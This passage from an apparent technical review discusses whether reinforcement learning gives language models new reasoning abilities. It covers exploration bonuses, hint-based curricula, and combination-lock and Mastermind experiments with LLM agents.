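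*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the same view with different evidence. It finds that reinforcement learning mostly reorders tokens the base model already considers likely, at a few points in the text where the next token is uncertain. A method that adjusts only those points, using the base model's own samples and no reinforcement learning, matched or beat models fully trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks, with far less computation.

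The strongest evidence that training can add new abilities comes from runs that last longer or explore deliberately. The ProRL paper reported that its recipe, which combines long training runs with resets of the reference policy, enlarged the set of problems a model could solve. Yang's measurements don't support this for the released ProRL v2, whose entire gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing answers within that limit. The results with deliberate exploration, described below, are stronger evidence because the trained model matches or exceeds the base model's success rate even with many samples.

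Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If a base model has a 0.5 chance of getting each step right, it will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so the problem will probably appear unsolvable in 1,024 samples. Training on shorter problems could raise the chance of a right step to 0.9, and the model would then solve the long problem 12% of the time. Each update would have reinforced something the model could already sample, but the model would still have gained a useful new ability. A curriculum works this way, and the comparisons above can't rule out this effect in longer or larger training runs. They suggest, however, that the standard recipes, at the sizes tested, mainly make existing abilities more reliable.

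### Exploration bonuses from the model's own representations

A count of visits is useless for texts that never repeat. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, instead measure novelty with the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it predicts the next token. They average these over a response to get a vector $h$, and give the response the bonus

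$$h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

where the sum runs over the group's responses and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the vectors have length 1. If seven of eight responses point in one direction and the eighth at right angles to them, the seven get a bonus of 1/8 each and the eighth gets 1/2.

This bonus can give a training signal even when every answer in a group is wrong, because the rewards then differ only in the bonus. Under the GRPO formula above, the weight of the bonus cancels in such a group, so even a tiny bonus produces a full-sized update. The model moves towards unusual wrong answers, much as an optimistic learner on the combination lock moves towards untried actions.

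Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without training, using it to choose which responses to check from a large pool. It improved the efficiency of checking by more than 50% for a 14-billion-parameter model on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, with the largest gains on the hardest questions. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, probably because their representations were poorer.

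They then added the bonus to the reward in GRPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), the model did as well with 80 samples as ordinary GRPO did with 256. With many samples, ordinary GRPO did worse than the base model, but the version with the bonus did not. Its responses were also less likely under the base model, as one would expect if it had found new approaches. The evidence comes from one model and, on AIME, few problems.

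*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety differently, scoring a set of responses by its average reward times the diversity of its strategies, as judged by another language model. A wrong answer can gain from this if it adds variety to a set that also contains right ones. Pass@k rose by up to 20% on mathematics tests. But because the score is a product, a set with no right answer gets 0 however varied it is, so the method helps a model keep several successful strategies but doesn't help it find the first one.

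### Starting from part of a solution

If the model never reaches a right answer by itself, a developer can supply the beginning of one. In the 20-step example with a chance of 0.5 per step, a model that receives the first 15 steps completes the rest on average once in 32 attempts. Once it has learned those last five steps, the developer can supply only the first 10, and so on, as in backward learning on the lock. The supplied steps serve as the recorded states with good coverage, and they must come from a solution that someone has already found.

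The lock's guarantee does not fully carry over, because the model must also learn to do without the help. Yang tested a related idea on an 8-billion-parameter model, using physics problems that it almost never solved. Yang tried five ways of supplying each problem's physical setup during training, meaning the principles and quantities that the solution starts from. This changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show that it worked better than ordinary training on new problems. QuestA and KnowRL, two released models trained with hints or similar help, solved few problems that their base models could not, with a net gain of at most 1.8 percentage points.

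These results are discouraging, but the experiment was small, and it tested supplying the setup rather than moving the starting point back step by step. The results fit Yang's observation that reward raises the success rate on a problem only after the model has sampled a success on it.

### A literal combination lock

*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) tested language models on guessing the code to a combination lock. The code had three different digits, so there were $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ possibilities, and an agent had eight attempts. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so an agent could learn only from the text it received.

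Their own agent uses posterior sampling, a classical method of directed exploration. One copy of the language model keeps a written summary of the information so far about the code. A second copy draws one code that fits the summary, and a third enters digits as if that code were right. The first copy then updates the summary with the result. The agent explores without being prompted to, because every attempt tests a code that might still be correct.

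Over 20 trials with GPT-4o, the posterior sampling agent had lower regret than three other designs. In-context policy iteration, which estimates the value of each action from past attempts, never received a reward and ended up choosing at random. An agent that put its past attempts into the prompt did better, but leaving some out at random to encourage variety made it worse. Reflexion, which writes advice to itself after each attempt, tended at first to recommend exploring without specifying how. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 helped all the agents, but the best of the other designs with DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

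The feedback makes this lock much easier than the standard one. After each digit, even if it has already made a mistake, the agent learns whether the digit is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code, or is not in the code at all. A careful player can enter 012, 345 and 678 to find the three digits and narrow their order to at most three possibilities. The player then needs at most two more attempts. If the feedback showed only whether the agent was still on the correct path, a careful player would need 13 attempts on average. If the only feedback was the lock opening, the average would be about 360. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can use informative feedback, and provides little evidence about what happens without it.

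Posterior sampling also wastes positions here, because it keeps entering a digit after identifying it as correct instead of using that position to test something new. Arumugam and Griffiths built a second agent that weighs an action's expected loss against the information it would provide, and this agent opened the lock faster.

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) object in *ABBEL* that the posterior-sampling agent depends on a hand-written description of what it knows at the start and on a fixed, suboptimal rule for choosing actions. They tested whether models can manage with only a general instruction to keep a written summary. The five tasks included Mastermind, a code-guessing game whose feedback gives only how many guessed digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the code. Models that saw only their own summary generally did worse than models that saw the full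 history, because errors in the summary carried over to later turns. These errors were most common in Mastermind and the word game Wordle, where interpreting the feedback takes the most reasoning.
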